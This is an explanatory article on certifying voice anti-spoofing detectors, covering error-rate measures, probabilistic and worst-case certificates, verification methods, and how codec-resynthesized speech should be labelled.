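# Certifying voice anti-spoofing systems against audio transformations and neural speech generation

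## What does a voice anti-spoofing system decide, and what can be guaranteed about it?

A voice anti-spoofing system classifies a speech recording as either bona fide, meaning recorded from a real person, or spoof, meaning generated or converted by a machine and presented as real. Engineers first built these systems to protect automatic speaker verification, which checks from the voice whether a caller is who they claim to be. In that setting, the system is called a countermeasure. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, notes that the term "deepfake detector" implies that the target is a human listener. Both kinds of system make the same decision, and "detector" here refers to either.

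Spoofs come from several kinds of speech generator. A text-to-speech system turns written text into speech. Classical systems use a few fixed voices that professional actors recorded in a studio. Voice cloning is text-to-speech in the voice of a chosen person, made from a fairly small sample of that person's speech; some of the research systems that King describes need only about three seconds. Voice conversion takes a sentence spoken by one person and renders the same utterance in someone else's voice. Some models do both text-to-speech and voice conversion, and others can change a few words inside a genuine recording. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) evaluate their own company's detector on test sets in which a recording counts as a spoof if even one segment has been edited.

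Voice anti-spoofing detectors are needed wherever a voice counts as evidence of who is speaking. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition of a series of public challenges in which research teams compete on common data. This edition models two such situations. In one, an attacker clones a victim's voice and posts the result on social media to defame them. In the other, the attacker feeds synthetic speech into a telephone line to get past speaker verification. Attackers also use cloned voices to defraud people. In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, received a message that seemed to come from the parent company's chief executive, and then a phone call in the cloned voice of a lawyer. According to Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice*, the bank transferred about €95 million abroad, of which about €36 million is still missing.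 A detector on that line would have had to judge a single call, including any distortion from the phone connection, with no information about the generator that produced the voice.

### From waveform to decision

Many current detectors combine a large encoder, already trained to extract general features of speech, with a much smaller back end that turns those features into a decision. In *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022) paired XLS-R as the encoder with AASIST as the back end, a combination researchers still use widely.

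XLS-R belongs to the wav2vec 2.0 family of neural networks, which learn from unlabelled audio by self-supervision. Training masks stretches of a recording, and the network must identify the true content of each gap among distractors. *XLS-R* (2021) used nearly half a million hours of speech in 128 languages. All of it was bona fide, so the encoder is not trained on spoofs until engineers fine-tune it together with the back end on labelled examples.

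The system used by Tak and colleagues first crops or repeats a voice recording to 64,600 samples, about four seconds. XLS-R converts these samples into 201 frames, one for every 20 milliseconds, each represented by 1,024 numbers. Another layer reduces the 1,024 numbers to 128, producing a grid with time along one side and learned features along the other. The back end treats the feature side much as an older system would treat frequency. Pooling and a stack of convolutional layers shrink the grid to 42 by 67 positions, with 64 numbers at each.

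AASIST then builds two graphs from this grid, a spectral one with a node for each of the 42 feature positions and a temporal one with a node for each of the 67 moments. In each graph, an attention step updates every node with a weighted mixture of the others, so the network can combine traces from different moments. A pooling step keeps the highest-scoring half of the nodes, 21 spectral and 33 temporal, and the network joins them into one graph of 54. An extra "stack node" summarizes the whole graph. Two parallel branches process the joined graph, and the network keeps the larger of their two values at each position. It then takes the maximum and the average over the spectral nodes, does the same for the temporal nodes, and appends the stack node, which gives 160 numbers in all. A last layer reduces these to two, one for each class.

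Those two outputs are scaled to add up to one, so they act as probabilities. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) introduces the certification method PV-VASM and tests it on a detector of this design. The paper writes the detector's output as f(x) = (p₁, p₂), where p₁ is the probability of spoof and p₂ that of bona fide. The decision, h(x), is the class with the larger probability, which with two classes amounts to a threshold of 1/2.

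### What an equal error rate measures

The operator can choose a threshold other than 1/2. Raising the threshold for accepting speech as bona fide lets fewer spoofs through but flags more real people. King considers it one of the field's fundamental difficulties that any operating point will mislabel some genuine speech.

A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose a system gives ten real recordings bona fide scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.35, and gives ten spoofs scores of 0.62, 0.47, 0.41, 0.30, 0.22, 0.17, 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02.

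| Threshold | Real recordings flagged as spoof (false alarms) | Spoofs passed as real (missed spoofs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At 0.5 the two error rates coincide at 10%, and that is the equal error rate, or EER. Lower is better, and 50% is no better than tossing a coin. (Much of the literature, including *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026), uses the words the other way round: there a "miss" is a rejected real recording and a "false alarm" an accepted spoof. The EER comes out the same.)

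If all twenty scores are halved, their order does not change, so the EER is still 10%, now at a threshold of 0.25. But a detector that still uses a threshold of 0.5 rejects all ten real people. This happens with real models too. In *SpAArSIST*, Firc, Staněk and colleagues (2026) compared variants of the XLS-R and AASIST design on In-the-Wild, a collection of deepfakes that had circulated publicly. The original design had an EER of 4.64%. One simplified variant had an EER of 2.26%, the lowest they list, but its detection cost at a fixed threshold was 1.876, against 0.291 for the original. This cost, as set out by Wang and colleagues, is roughly 1.9 times the share of real speech rejected plus the share of spoofs accepted. A detector that rejected everything would score 1.9, only slightly worse than the simplified variant at that threshold.

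An EER also describes only the recordings on which it was measured. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an overall EER of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5, which pools attacks with EERs from 0.48% to 7.74%. Selvarajan and colleagues quote results in which the EER of the same XLS-R and AASIST model on fakes from social media ranges from 27.65% to 49.40%, depending on its training data. Their own detector reaches 0.14% on ASVspoof 5, with 521 errors in 680,774 recordings. This is a very strong result, but it does not logically imply anything about performance on the same recordings after an untested filter, or on speech from a generator that was not in the set. They also write that such a benchmark does not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector.

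A certificate is a proved statement about the detector's decisions that holds whenever its stated conditions are met.

### Three statements one might prove

The most demanding certificate concerns every change in a defined set. Let S(x) be a set of altered versions of a recording x, for instance all waveforms that differ from x by no more than a certain amount. The statement is:

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in S(x).

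This is a worst-case certificate, so a single exception in the set makes it false. Randomized smoothing can provide such certificates. It replaces the detector with a majority vote of the detector's decisions on noisy copies of the input.

One can ask for less and put a limit on how often the decision changes. Let φ(x, θ) be the recording after a transformation with setting θ, where θ is random. The transformation might be a low-pass filter, which removes everything above a cut-off frequency, with the cut-off drawn evenly from between 2.5 and 3 kHz. The failure rate for this recording is q(x), and the statement is that it lies below a tolerance ε:

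q(x) = P[h(φ(x, θ)) ≠ h(x)] < ε.

The distribution of θ is part of the claim. If the tester draws mostly mild settings, q(x) will probably fall, even though neither the detector nor the recording has changed.

For a speech generator there need be no original recording to compare with. Let g(t, θ) be the audio that a generator g produces from a random text t with random settings θ, such as the voice or the speaking rate. Everything it produces is spoof, so a failure is an output that the detector accepts as real:

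q(g) = P[h(g(t, θ)) = bona fide] < ε.

This statement applies to the generator's output as a whole, under a particular choice of texts and settings, and does not guarantee anything about any single fake. In voice cloning, the reference sample of the target speaker is another input, which the tester can hold fixed or vary. Kushnir and colleagues designed their method for both random transformations and generators, and the statements it produces for each are probabilistic certificates.

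For a single recording, a worst-case certificate is stronger than a probabilistic one. If the decision holds on all of S(x), the failure rate is zero under any distribution that draws only from S(x). The converse does not hold, because a low failure rate still allows some failures. For example, if a detector's decision flips on 0.01% of the filter settings in some range, a certificate with ε = 0.001 is true for that range, but the worst-case certificate is false. One failure in 10,000 may be acceptable on a phone network, where the settings vary without regard to the detector, but an attacker can search for the settings that cause it.

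### Tolerance and error level

Nobody can test every filter setting, so a probabilistic certificate usually has to be based on a sample, which may be unrepresentative. The certification procedure therefore needs a second small number, the error level α, which is the allowed probability that it issues a false certificate.

With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the tester draws 688 filter settings at random, and the detector keeps its decision on every one. If the true failure rate q(x) were 1% or more, the probability of this result would be at most 0.99⁶⁸⁸, which is just under 0.001. The tester may therefore certify that q(x) < 0.01. The detector may still fail on almost 1% of settings. Before the draw, there was also a chance of up to 0.1% that a detector with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass. This chance applies to each certificate, so testing 1,000 recordings could produce up to one false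 certificate on average.

Reducing ε also takes far more draws than reducing α. In this scheme, making α a thousand times smaller, one in a million, roughly doubles the number of draws, to 1,375. Making ε only ten times smaller, with α left at 0.001, raises the number to 6,905. A tiny α therefore requires few extra draws, and it can make a loose certificate look precise. PV-VASM calculates its bound differently, but ε and α have the same roles there. Kushnir and colleagues set α to 10⁻⁶ in their tests of audio transformations and report results for tolerances from 10⁻⁵ to 0.05. They call α the "confidence level", which can mislead, since it is a limit on error. A reader who took 10⁻⁶ for the detector's failure rate, where the certificate allows 0.05, would be wrong by a factor of 50,000.

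### Stable and wrong

The worst-case certificate and the one for random transformations both compare the detector's decision on an altered recording with its decision on the original. Neither takes into account the recording's true label. A detector that calls everything bona fide therefore satisfies both for every recording, every transformation and every ε, because its decision never changes, even though it accepts every spoofed recording.

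Real detectors are not that crude, but they still have this problem. Suppose a good voice clone gets a bona fide score of 0.98. That score is far from the threshold, so moderate noise or filtering may well leave it on the same side. Mistakes made with higher confidence therefore tend to be easier to certify.

The certificate for a generator does include the label, so a detector that accepts everything fails it, with q(g) = 1. A detector that labels everything as spoof passes for every current or future generator, but it also rejects every genuine caller. The certificate therefore means little without a corresponding figure for real speech. Stability is also the wrong goal for voice cloning. Kushnir and colleagues point out that cloning a real voice changes the label from bona fide to spoof, so the detector's decision should change too.

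Their summary measure, probabilistically certified accuracy (PCA), addresses this by requiring correctness separately. A recording counts only if the detector labels it correctly, the bound on its failure rate is below ε, and the error of the procedure is within its limit. Suppose the detector labels 180 of 200 test recordings correctly, and 150 of those are also certified. Of the 20 it labels incorrectly, 15 are certified too. PCA is then 150 out of 200, or 75%, while counting all stable decisions would give 165 out of 200, or 82.5%. In their experiments, Kushnir and colleagues verified only recordings that the detector had already classified correctly, so their PCA figures for audio transformations reflect stability and exclude the detector's ordinary mistakes.

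The correctness condition can be checked only when someone knows the true label, as with a test set. Nobody knows it on a live call, so a tester could certify at most that the verdict would probably have been the same over a worse line, which can be true even if the verdict is wrong.

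## Why have spoofing detectors rarely been certified?

Few speech systems of any kind have been certified. About six known works from 2019 to 2026 certify speech systems, and only one of them deals with spoofing detectors.

The earliest work, *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019), concerns speaker identification, which attributes a recording to one of a set of known speakers. It replaced the usual design, which did not suit randomized smoothing, with a small network of three convolutional layers and computed certificates for that network. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, verified small networks that recognize single spoken words. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, proved a certificate for the transcript error rate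 of systems that transcribe whole sentences, but wrote that computing it on large models remained an open problem. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, adapted smoothing certificates from images to larger speaker recognition models. Three of them then worked on PV-VASM, the method for spoofing detectors that Kushnir and colleagues published in March 2026.

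*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, June 2026) added certificates for spoken keywords and environmental sounds. The only earlier certified audio work it cites is by Olivier and Raj and by Korzh and colleagues, so even specialists do not seem to know all the earlier work.

Other researchers have used smoothing without issuing certificates. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which concerns speaker recognition, treats it as a practical defence and reports that it also works against kinds of change the theorem does not cover. Many researchers have also studied attacks. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) screened nearly 5,000 records and kept 86 studies for *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*.

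### Small changes and synthetic voices

A common explanation is that certification was first developed for images. Researchers worried that an attacker could add a faint pattern to a picture, so they certified all pictures within a small distance of the original. For speech, the same approach covers waveforms that stay close to a recording, either at each sample or in the total energy of the difference.

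This kind of closeness between waveforms has little to do with how speech sounds. If a pure tone of 200 Hz is delayed by 2.5 milliseconds, half a cycle, it sounds the same, but every peak now sits where a trough was, and the difference between the two waveforms has twice the amplitude of the tone itself. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which measures in decibels how much stronger the signal is than the disturbance, is then −6 dB. The certificates of Park and colleagues typically cover disturbances at 66 to 91 dB, where the signal has at least about 2,000 times the amplitude of the disturbance. A cloned sentence has its own timing, pitch and breathing, so a set this small is unlikely to contain both a genuine recording and a clone of it.

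This explains why there are no worst-case guarantees against clones, but not why there are no certificates at all. Attackers also make small changes to fakes. Kamel and colleagues describe "adversarial spoofing", in which an attacker adds a faint disturbance to a fake so that it passes both speaker verification and the detector. They suggest 0.002 per sample as a starting limit for an imperceptible disturbance, but warn that the same amount can be inaudible in some frequency bands and obvious in others. A certificate for small changes would still have partly addressed this attack.

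A certificate would also have been easier to obtain for a detector than for a speech recognizer. Smoothing depends on a majority vote, and Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically produce 100 different transcripts, so there is usually no majority. A detector has only two possible answers, so a majority is easy to find. Yet speech recognition had a certificate, at least in theory, five years before spoofing detection did.

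Speech generators pose a separate difficulty because text-to-speech has no original recording x on which to centre the set S(x). Voice cloning uses a reference recording, but the output can contain entirely different words.

One could instead verify the detector on everything a generator can produce, treating the two as one long network. The tester would then have to compute bounds for the generator too, which an outsider cannot do when a commercial service keeps its model private. Kushnir and colleagues' probabilistic certificate for generators avoids this problem because it needs no neighbourhood.

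That certificate is mathematically close to the one for audio transformations and uses the same kind of bound. The bound uses only the detector's scores on random draws, so it does not depend on how the audio was produced, although Kushnir and colleagues write that CC-Cert, the earlier probabilistic method from which they take it, offers no guarantee for neural generators. The missing neighbourhood rules out one type of certificate and seems to have discouraged people from looking for another.

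### Passing a whole set through a network

Smoothing and PV-VASM both run the model on random samples. Deterministic verification instead passes the whole set S(x) through the network at once and calculates lower and upper bounds on each class's score. If the lower bound for the right class is above the upper bound for the wrong one, the decision holds for every member of the set.

The simplest way to certify a detector is to track the range of values each number in the network can take. Suppose a recording is represented by two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5, and the detector answers "bona fide" when the first is larger. A disturbance can shift each by up to 0.1. The first layer computes their sum, which must lie between 1.3 and 1.7, and their difference, which must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. From these ranges, the second layer computes half the sum of the two results, which gives 0.8 to 1.2, and half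 their difference, which gives 0.3 to 0.7.

In fact the second layer undoes the first. Half of (a + b) + (a − b) is just a, so the first output is the first input and can only lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The calculated interval is twice as wide because it combines the smallest sum, which needs b = 0.4, with the smallest difference, which needs b = 0.6. No single recording has both. If the same pair of layers repeats, the error doubles each time:

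| Layers | Range of first number | Range of second number | Smallest provable lead of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 0.2 to 1.8 | −0.3 to 1.3 | −1.1 |

From four layers on the proof fails, although this network returns its input unchanged and its decision never changes.

The remedy is to keep the formulas as well as the ranges. If the verifier stores the sum as a + b and the difference as a − b, it can substitute these back, and the surplus cancels. Polyhedral verification, which Ryou and colleagues use in their verifier, PROVER, is based on this idea. Its bounds are exact at any depth as long as the network only adds and multiplies by fixed weights. Real networks also contain curved functions, which cause some loss of precision.

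PROVER handles LSTMs, recurrent networks that process speech frame by frame and carry a memory forward. Their update multiplies the outputs of S-shaped functions, which produces a curved surface. PROVER bounds that surface between two planes. To find the lower plane, it samples points on the surface, fits a plane as closely as possible beneath them, and shifts the plane down until it lies under the whole surface.

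The tightest plane at each step does not always give the best final bound, so PROVER prepares five candidate planes and tunes a mixture of them to raise the final margin. In a worked example with a single LSTM cell, the tuned mixture raises the worst-case margin from the −0.11 given by the tightest planes to 0.01, which is enough to prove the decision.

### How far this reaches in speech

Ryou and colleagues tested PROVER on two speech classifiers. One recognizes spoken digits with 83.6% accuracy, using two LSTM layers of 32 units each. The other recognizes 35 single words with 80% accuracy, using two layers of 50 units each. Judging by their layer sizes, the classifiers have roughly 18,000 and 43,000 weights. The XLS-R encoder in a typical spoofing detector has about 300 million, some 7,000 times as many as the larger classifier.

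The certified changes were also tiny. For the digits, Ryou and colleagues allowed disturbances from −90 to −70 dB relative to the loudest sample. PROVER's simpler method, which doesn't use tuned mixtures, certified 86% of recordings at −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB. For the 35 words, the tuned method certified 75% at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. A 16-bit audio file stores each sample as a whole number up to about 32,768. If the loudest sample fills that scale, −90 dB is about one unit and −100 dB is a third of a unit, which would disappear in rounding.

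Part of the difficulty comes from processing the audio before it reaches the network. Speech systems often convert sound into energy per frequency band, which involves squaring and taking logarithms. When Ryou and colleagues used plain intervals for those two steps, the simpler method certified 61% of digits instead of 86% at −90 dB, and 20% instead of 70% at −80 dB.

The number of frames mattered most. In tests on images of handwritten digits, which the network read in slices, PROVER certified 91% with four slices and 63% with seven, at the same disturbance. Extra layers did little harm once PROVER tuned the planes, and it still certified 95% with three layers and four slices. XLS-R produces 201 frames from four seconds of speech. These figures do not carry over directly because XLS-R is a transformer, not a recurrent network, though Ryou and colleagues expect their method to extend to transformers.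 Their largest test, on motion-sensor data, used a network of roughly two million weights, about 150 times smaller than XLS-R.

Scale is therefore a good explanation for why current detectors lack deterministic certificates, but a weaker one for earlier detectors. According to King, the rules of the 2021 ASVspoof challenge did not allow large pre-trained encoders, which became common only afterwards. PROVER already existed by 2021. A small detector would in one respect have been easier to verify than the word classifier, because the verifier must bound only one difference between outputs when there are two classes, compared with 34 for 35 words.

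### What the challenges measured

Public challenges have shaped this field since 2015, when 16 teams entered the first ASVspoof; by 2019 there were 63. A second series, ADD (Audio Deep synthesis Detection), started in 2022 with Mandarin speech and 42 entries. Each system returns one score per recording, and the challenges rank systems by EER or a similar error measure.

Teams don't need a certificate to enter a spoofing detection challenge, and having one does not improve their rank. King warns that teams in a public contest may prefer proven approaches to novel ones, and that a challenge's measures can stay in use after they stop being useful. In speech synthesis, for example, the Blizzard Challenge made average listener ratings the standard in 2005, and nearly two decades later a consensus was emerging that they were no longer suitable. The EER may also have outlasted its usefulness.

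The challenges covered some relevant conditions. The 2021 ASVspoof edition put recordings through telephone transmission and compression, and ASVspoof 5 included adversarial attacks for the first time, as Kamel and colleagues note. But teams receive each recording with the distortion already applied and score it once, so the results cannot show how often a detector's decision on the same recording would change under other settings.

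Teams also don't have to choose a threshold in advance to report an EER, but a tester has to fix one before drawing any samples for a certificate. A team can therefore compete on EER for years without choosing a decision rule that could be certified.

Still, challenges cannot be the whole explanation. Image recognition also revolved around scores on fixed test sets, and certification developed there anyway.

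### Why not simply sample?

One objection to all of these explanations is that a tester could always have drawn random cases, counted the failures and calculated a limit on the true failure rate. This works for a network of any size and requires no access to its internals. Park and colleagues use a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The earlier calculation with 688 filter settings would work just as well with 688 independent fakes from one generator.

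The objection is largely right, because the theorems needed for a basic probabilistic certificate already existed. However, the method has requirements that challenge results do not usually meet.

The draws must be independent and come from a fixed distribution, which Kushnir and colleagues assume is known. Challenge organizers choose their generators, speakers and texts to make a varied and difficult test. The same speakers and texts may recur, so the draws may not be independent. The selection also does not represent any stated population of fakes, so even a precise limit calculated from it would apply to an undefined distribution.

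Certification also requires many samples. For most of their audio transformations, Kushnir and colleagues made 20,000 altered copies of each recording. With 300 recordings, that is six million runs of the detector for one type of transformation, almost nine times as many as it takes to score the ASVspoof 5 test set once. For text-to-speech, they used 130,000 synthetic recordings from the open-source generator Vosk and 200,000 from another, F5, but only 3,000 from the commercial service ElevenLabs.

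Probably the most important reason is that the organizers of the ASVspoof challenges wanted to know how detectors would handle new kinds of attack. In the first challenge, detectors were near-perfect on the kinds of attack they had seen in training and very poor on a text-to-speech system they had not. King calls generalization to unseen methods the hardest problem in the field, and the organizers kept testing it in later challenges. A certificate based on sampling needs a generator that the tester can already run, so it does not cover generators that nobody has seen yet.

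## Which audio changes leave the label of a recording unchanged?

Certifying a detector against audio transformations is more practical than certifying it against speech generators in one respect, because the tester can filter or compress a recording as often as the calculation requires. But a detector does better on this certificate when its decision stays the same after the change, which is appropriate only if the change is label-preserving, meaning that it doesn't alter the recording's true label (bona fide or spoof).

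The label depends on how a recording was made, and not all researchers define it the same way. For ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues count speech as spoof if text-to-speech or voice conversion produced it. *What Counts as Real?* (Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues, 2026) calls a change "authenticity-preserving" if the words and the original speaker stay the same, whatever tool made the change. The two definitions agree on everyday processing but can lead to different labels for newer tools. Almost all of the disagreement concerns real speech, because fake speech that has been filtered, cleaned up or compressed is still fake under either definition.

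### Ordinary processing

Five kinds of change uncontroversially leave a recording's label unchanged. Gain multiplies every sample by the same number. A filter weakens some frequencies and leaves others alone. Noise adds a second sound to the speech. Reverberation adds many delayed, weaker copies of the speech, as the walls of a room do. MP3 compression splits the sound into frequency bands and stores less detail where louder components would mask it.

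Researchers rely on this agreement when they build training and test data. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) puts both real and fake speech through media codecs, including MP3, and keeps the original labels. Many teams in ASVspoof 5 trained on copies with added noise or reverberation. The training recipe in *GLAD* (2026) evens out loudness, flips the sign of the waveform and adds noise. It also applies harsh high-pass filtering to some real recordings, which remain bona fide. Real speech in standard datasets may contain more background noise than the fakes, so without this filtering a detector could learn to treat clean audio as fake.

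*Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (2026), a study of Brazilian political deepfakes, describes fakes mixed with babble made from other people's real speech. The mixed recordings contain genuine human voices but still count as spoof because the voice in the foreground is synthetic.

Processing such as a gain change never alters a recording's label, however severe it is, but it can remove the evidence for that label. With a gain of zero, a recording of a real person becomes silence, and no detector can determine where the silence came from. A sensible certificate therefore needs to limit how severe the changes can be, as well as list which changes it covers.

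*Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2025) uses sound quality to limit how strong a change can be. It tests ten detectors on 18 kinds of change and generally keeps only settings that score at least 3 out of 5 on ViSQOL, which estimates how good a listener would find the audio. This is a reasonable practical cut-off, but the score does not measure whether a change affects the evidence that detectors use. Speech with background music only 5 dB quieter than the voice still scored above 3, and most detectors handled it. But pitch shifting and time stretching severely reduced detection performance even when the sound quality remained high.

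### Pitch, voice quality and enhancement

A pitch shifter raises or lowers a voice without changing the length of the recording. Li and colleagues shift by up to two semitones in either direction and treat the label as unchanged. At those limits, a voice at 120 Hz moves to about 107 or 135 Hz. A much larger shift can make the speaker sound like somebody else, as voice conversion does, and voice conversion counts as spoof. No obvious number of semitones separates a slightly altered voice from a disguise. A certificate for shifts of up to two semitones is easy to defend, but one that extends to an octave would reward a detector for accepting some disguised voices as bona fide.

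Voice quality conversion makes a voice breathy or creaky and is meant to keep the speaker recognizable. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues consider that this preserves authenticity. But their tool is a voice conversion system that resynthesizes the whole utterance, so its output would count as a spoof under a literal reading of the ASVspoof 5 definition, even though the speaker and the words are the same.

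Speech enhancement removes noise or repairs damaged speech. *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* includes 2,000 real recordings, each processed separately by three enhancement systems, and counts all 6,000 results as bona fide. This label is easiest to accept when the system only suppresses unwanted sound. Some newer systems, such as the restoration model Sidon, generate a new waveform from features that a large speech model extracts from the old one. Wang and colleagues warn that neural enhancement might leave traces in real speech that resemble those in fakes.

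Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues fine-tuned DF-Arena 1B, a detector with a larger XLS-R encoder, on examples that included voice quality conversion. It then recognized only 11.8% of the real recordings restored with Sidon as bona fide. Adding Sidon examples to the training data raised the figure to 88%. The detector could learn the convention that restored recordings count as bona fide, but what it had learned about one harmless change, voice quality conversion, did not carry over to Sidon restoration.

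They propose four labels, which record separately whether the speech is real and whether somebody has processed it. A model with four outputs made only 2 mistakes on 8,000 recordings when recognizing processing. It was much worse at telling whether processed speech was real or fake, an error that the extra labels make visible but do not remove. It mistook 683 of 2,000 processed real recordings for processed fakes, and 229 of 2,000 processed fakes for processed real speech.

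### One decoder, two uses

Neural codecs are the hardest case. In a neural codec, a learned encoder cuts a recording into short frames and describes each frame by a list of numbers. A quantizer replaces each list with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and many codecs use further codebooks for the remaining error. The codec stores or sends only the index numbers of these entries, called tokens, and a learned decoder rebuilds the waveform from them.

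Such a codec can carry a real voice over a poor connection. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, give Google's Lyra as an example. But a speech generator can use the same kind of decoder without a recording of the sentence. In the text-to-speech system VALL-E, a language model takes a text and a three-second sample of the target voice and predicts tokens for the codec EnCodec. EnCodec's decoder then turns the tokens into sound.

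A neural codec's decoder computes every sample of the final waveform whether its tokens come from a real recording or a speech generator, and the source of the tokens is the only difference. If a generator predicted exactly the tokens that the encoder would extract from a real recording, a deterministic decoder would produce two identical waveforms with opposite labels, and no detector could classify both correctly. An exact match is very unlikely for a whole sentence, but generated tokens should become more like those of real speech as generators improve. A detector that relies on the decoder's traces cannot distinguish the two cases, because both contain them.

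The ASVspoof 5 organizers treated EnCodec as ordinary compression, applying it to both real and fake speech without changing the labels. They used it at 1.5 to 24 kilobits per second, alone or together with MP3, but left it out of the track that models telephone calls because it is not a telephone codec. EnCodec was the most difficult compression condition. In the part of the challenge that allowed pre-trained encoders, Wang and colleagues report a median detection cost of 0.26 for EnCodec among the better half of the entries, compared with less than 0.2 for the other groups of codecs. Some participants questioned whether the organizers had defined a spoof properly, and the organizers accept that the definition needs further discussion.

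In *CodecFake+*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) followed the opposite rule, labelling real recordings as spoof after passing them through the encoder and decoder of 31 codec models. The originals remained bona fide. Each real training sentence has 31 "fake" counterparts with the same speaker and words, about 1.3 million in all. They wanted to train detectors against generators that use codecs, but few were publicly available. Since these generators also end with a codec's decoder, they used the resynthesized speech as a stand-in for the generators' output. To test the detectors, they collected actual fakes from 17 generators.

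The paper contrasts its rule with that of ASVspoof 5 and says that the definition of a fake depends on the purpose. It doesn't claim that a compressed phone call is really a fake. Sound quality would not determine the label, since an automatic estimate of naturalness was 4.027 out of 5 for the originals and 4.028 for the versions from one codec, BigCodec.

### What each label does in training

Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, built a dataset to measure this conflict. It extends ASVspoof 5 with fakes from six text-to-speech systems that work with codec tokens. It also contains real speech passed through four of the codecs involved (EnCodec, Mimi, DAC and XCodec2). They trained two detectors with XLS-R as the encoder: X-AASIST, which uses the AASIST back end, and LWBN, whose back end concentrates on modelling bona fide speech.

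With raw real speech in the test, X-AASIST had an EER of 10.67% and LWBN had an EER of 10.00%. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the raw speech with resynthesized real speech and kept the same fakes, the EERs rose to 22.06% and 20.65%.

Error rates rose most for codecs whose generators had supplied fakes for training. X-AASIST's EER was 31.03% for real speech passed through Mimi and 24.50% for real speech passed through EnCodec. It was only 10.92% for XCodec2, whose generator was absent from the training data, but the detector also did poorly at detecting fakes from that generator, with an EER of 23.75% against raw real speech. The detector had probably learned to treat traces of particular codecs as signs of a fake, which helps it detect fakes from generators that use those codecs but makes it more likely to flag real callers whose speech passes through them.

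Xiao and colleagues then retrained the detectors with one codec at a time. During training they replaced each real recording with its resynthesized version half of the time, and either kept the bona fide label or switched it to spoof. These are the resulting changes in X-AASIST's EER, in percentage points, where a minus sign is an improvement:

| Codec in training | Labelled bona fide: test with raw real speech | Labelled bona fide: test with resynthesized real speech | Labelled spoof: test with raw real speech | Labelled spoof: test with resynthesized real speech |
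|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | +0.30 | −7.10 | +1.76 | +5.37 |
| Mimi | −2.00 | −10.77 | +0.83 | +4.91 |
| DAC | −2.81 | −8.69 | +5.31 | +8.54 |
| XCodec2 | +2.01 | −0.33 | +0.58 | −0.73 |

The tests with resynthesized speech favour the bona fide label because Xiao and colleagues kept that label in every test set. A detector trained on the other convention was penalized for following it. The tests with raw speech do not have this bias, and training with the bona fide label also gave better results there for three of the four codecs.

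When Xiao and colleagues labelled real speech passed through Mimi as bona fide, both detectors got worse at detecting fakes from CSM, a generator that uses Mimi's decoder. X-AASIST's EER on these fakes rose from 7.50% to 14.25%, and LWBN's rose from 4.25% to 16.33%.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the label should depend on the codec's purpose, with bona fide for codecs designed for compression and spoof for those designed for speech synthesis. The evidence for using the spoof label is rather weak. Labelling Mimi speech as spoof lowered X-AASIST's EER on CSM by only 1.33 points and slightly raised LWBN's. A codec's purpose also doesn't reliably show how a given file was made. EnCodec's designers intended it for compression, but VALL-E and other generators use it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that codecs that do both tasks well remain the main difficulty.

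### Existing detectors on compressed speech

Abdullah and colleagues explicitly assume that codec resynthesis preserves the label. They applied seven neural codecs to real and fake speech from three collections (ASVspoof 2019, In-the-Wild and Fake-or-Real), then ran seven existing detectors on the results without retraining them. Three of these detectors had been trained on resynthesized speech as a stand-in for fakes, as in *CodecFake+*. The table gives the mean EER over the three collections, before and after neural compression.

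| Detector | Resynthesized speech used as fakes in training? | Uncompressed | After neural codecs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | No | 29.3% | 23.3% |
| XLS-R-SLS | No | 6.0% | 23.4% |
| CLAD | No | 26.1% | 29.9% |
| RawNet2 with RawBoost | No | 26.7% | 30.3% |
| W2V2-AASIST | Yes | 4.7% | 25.2% |
| MMS-300M | Yes | 1.8% | 32.1% |
| XLS-R-2B | Yes | 0.8% | 36.4% |

XLS-R-2B had the worst single result, on Fake-or-Real. Its EER rose from 1.01% on the original recordings to an average of 51.2% after neural compression, which is about chance level.

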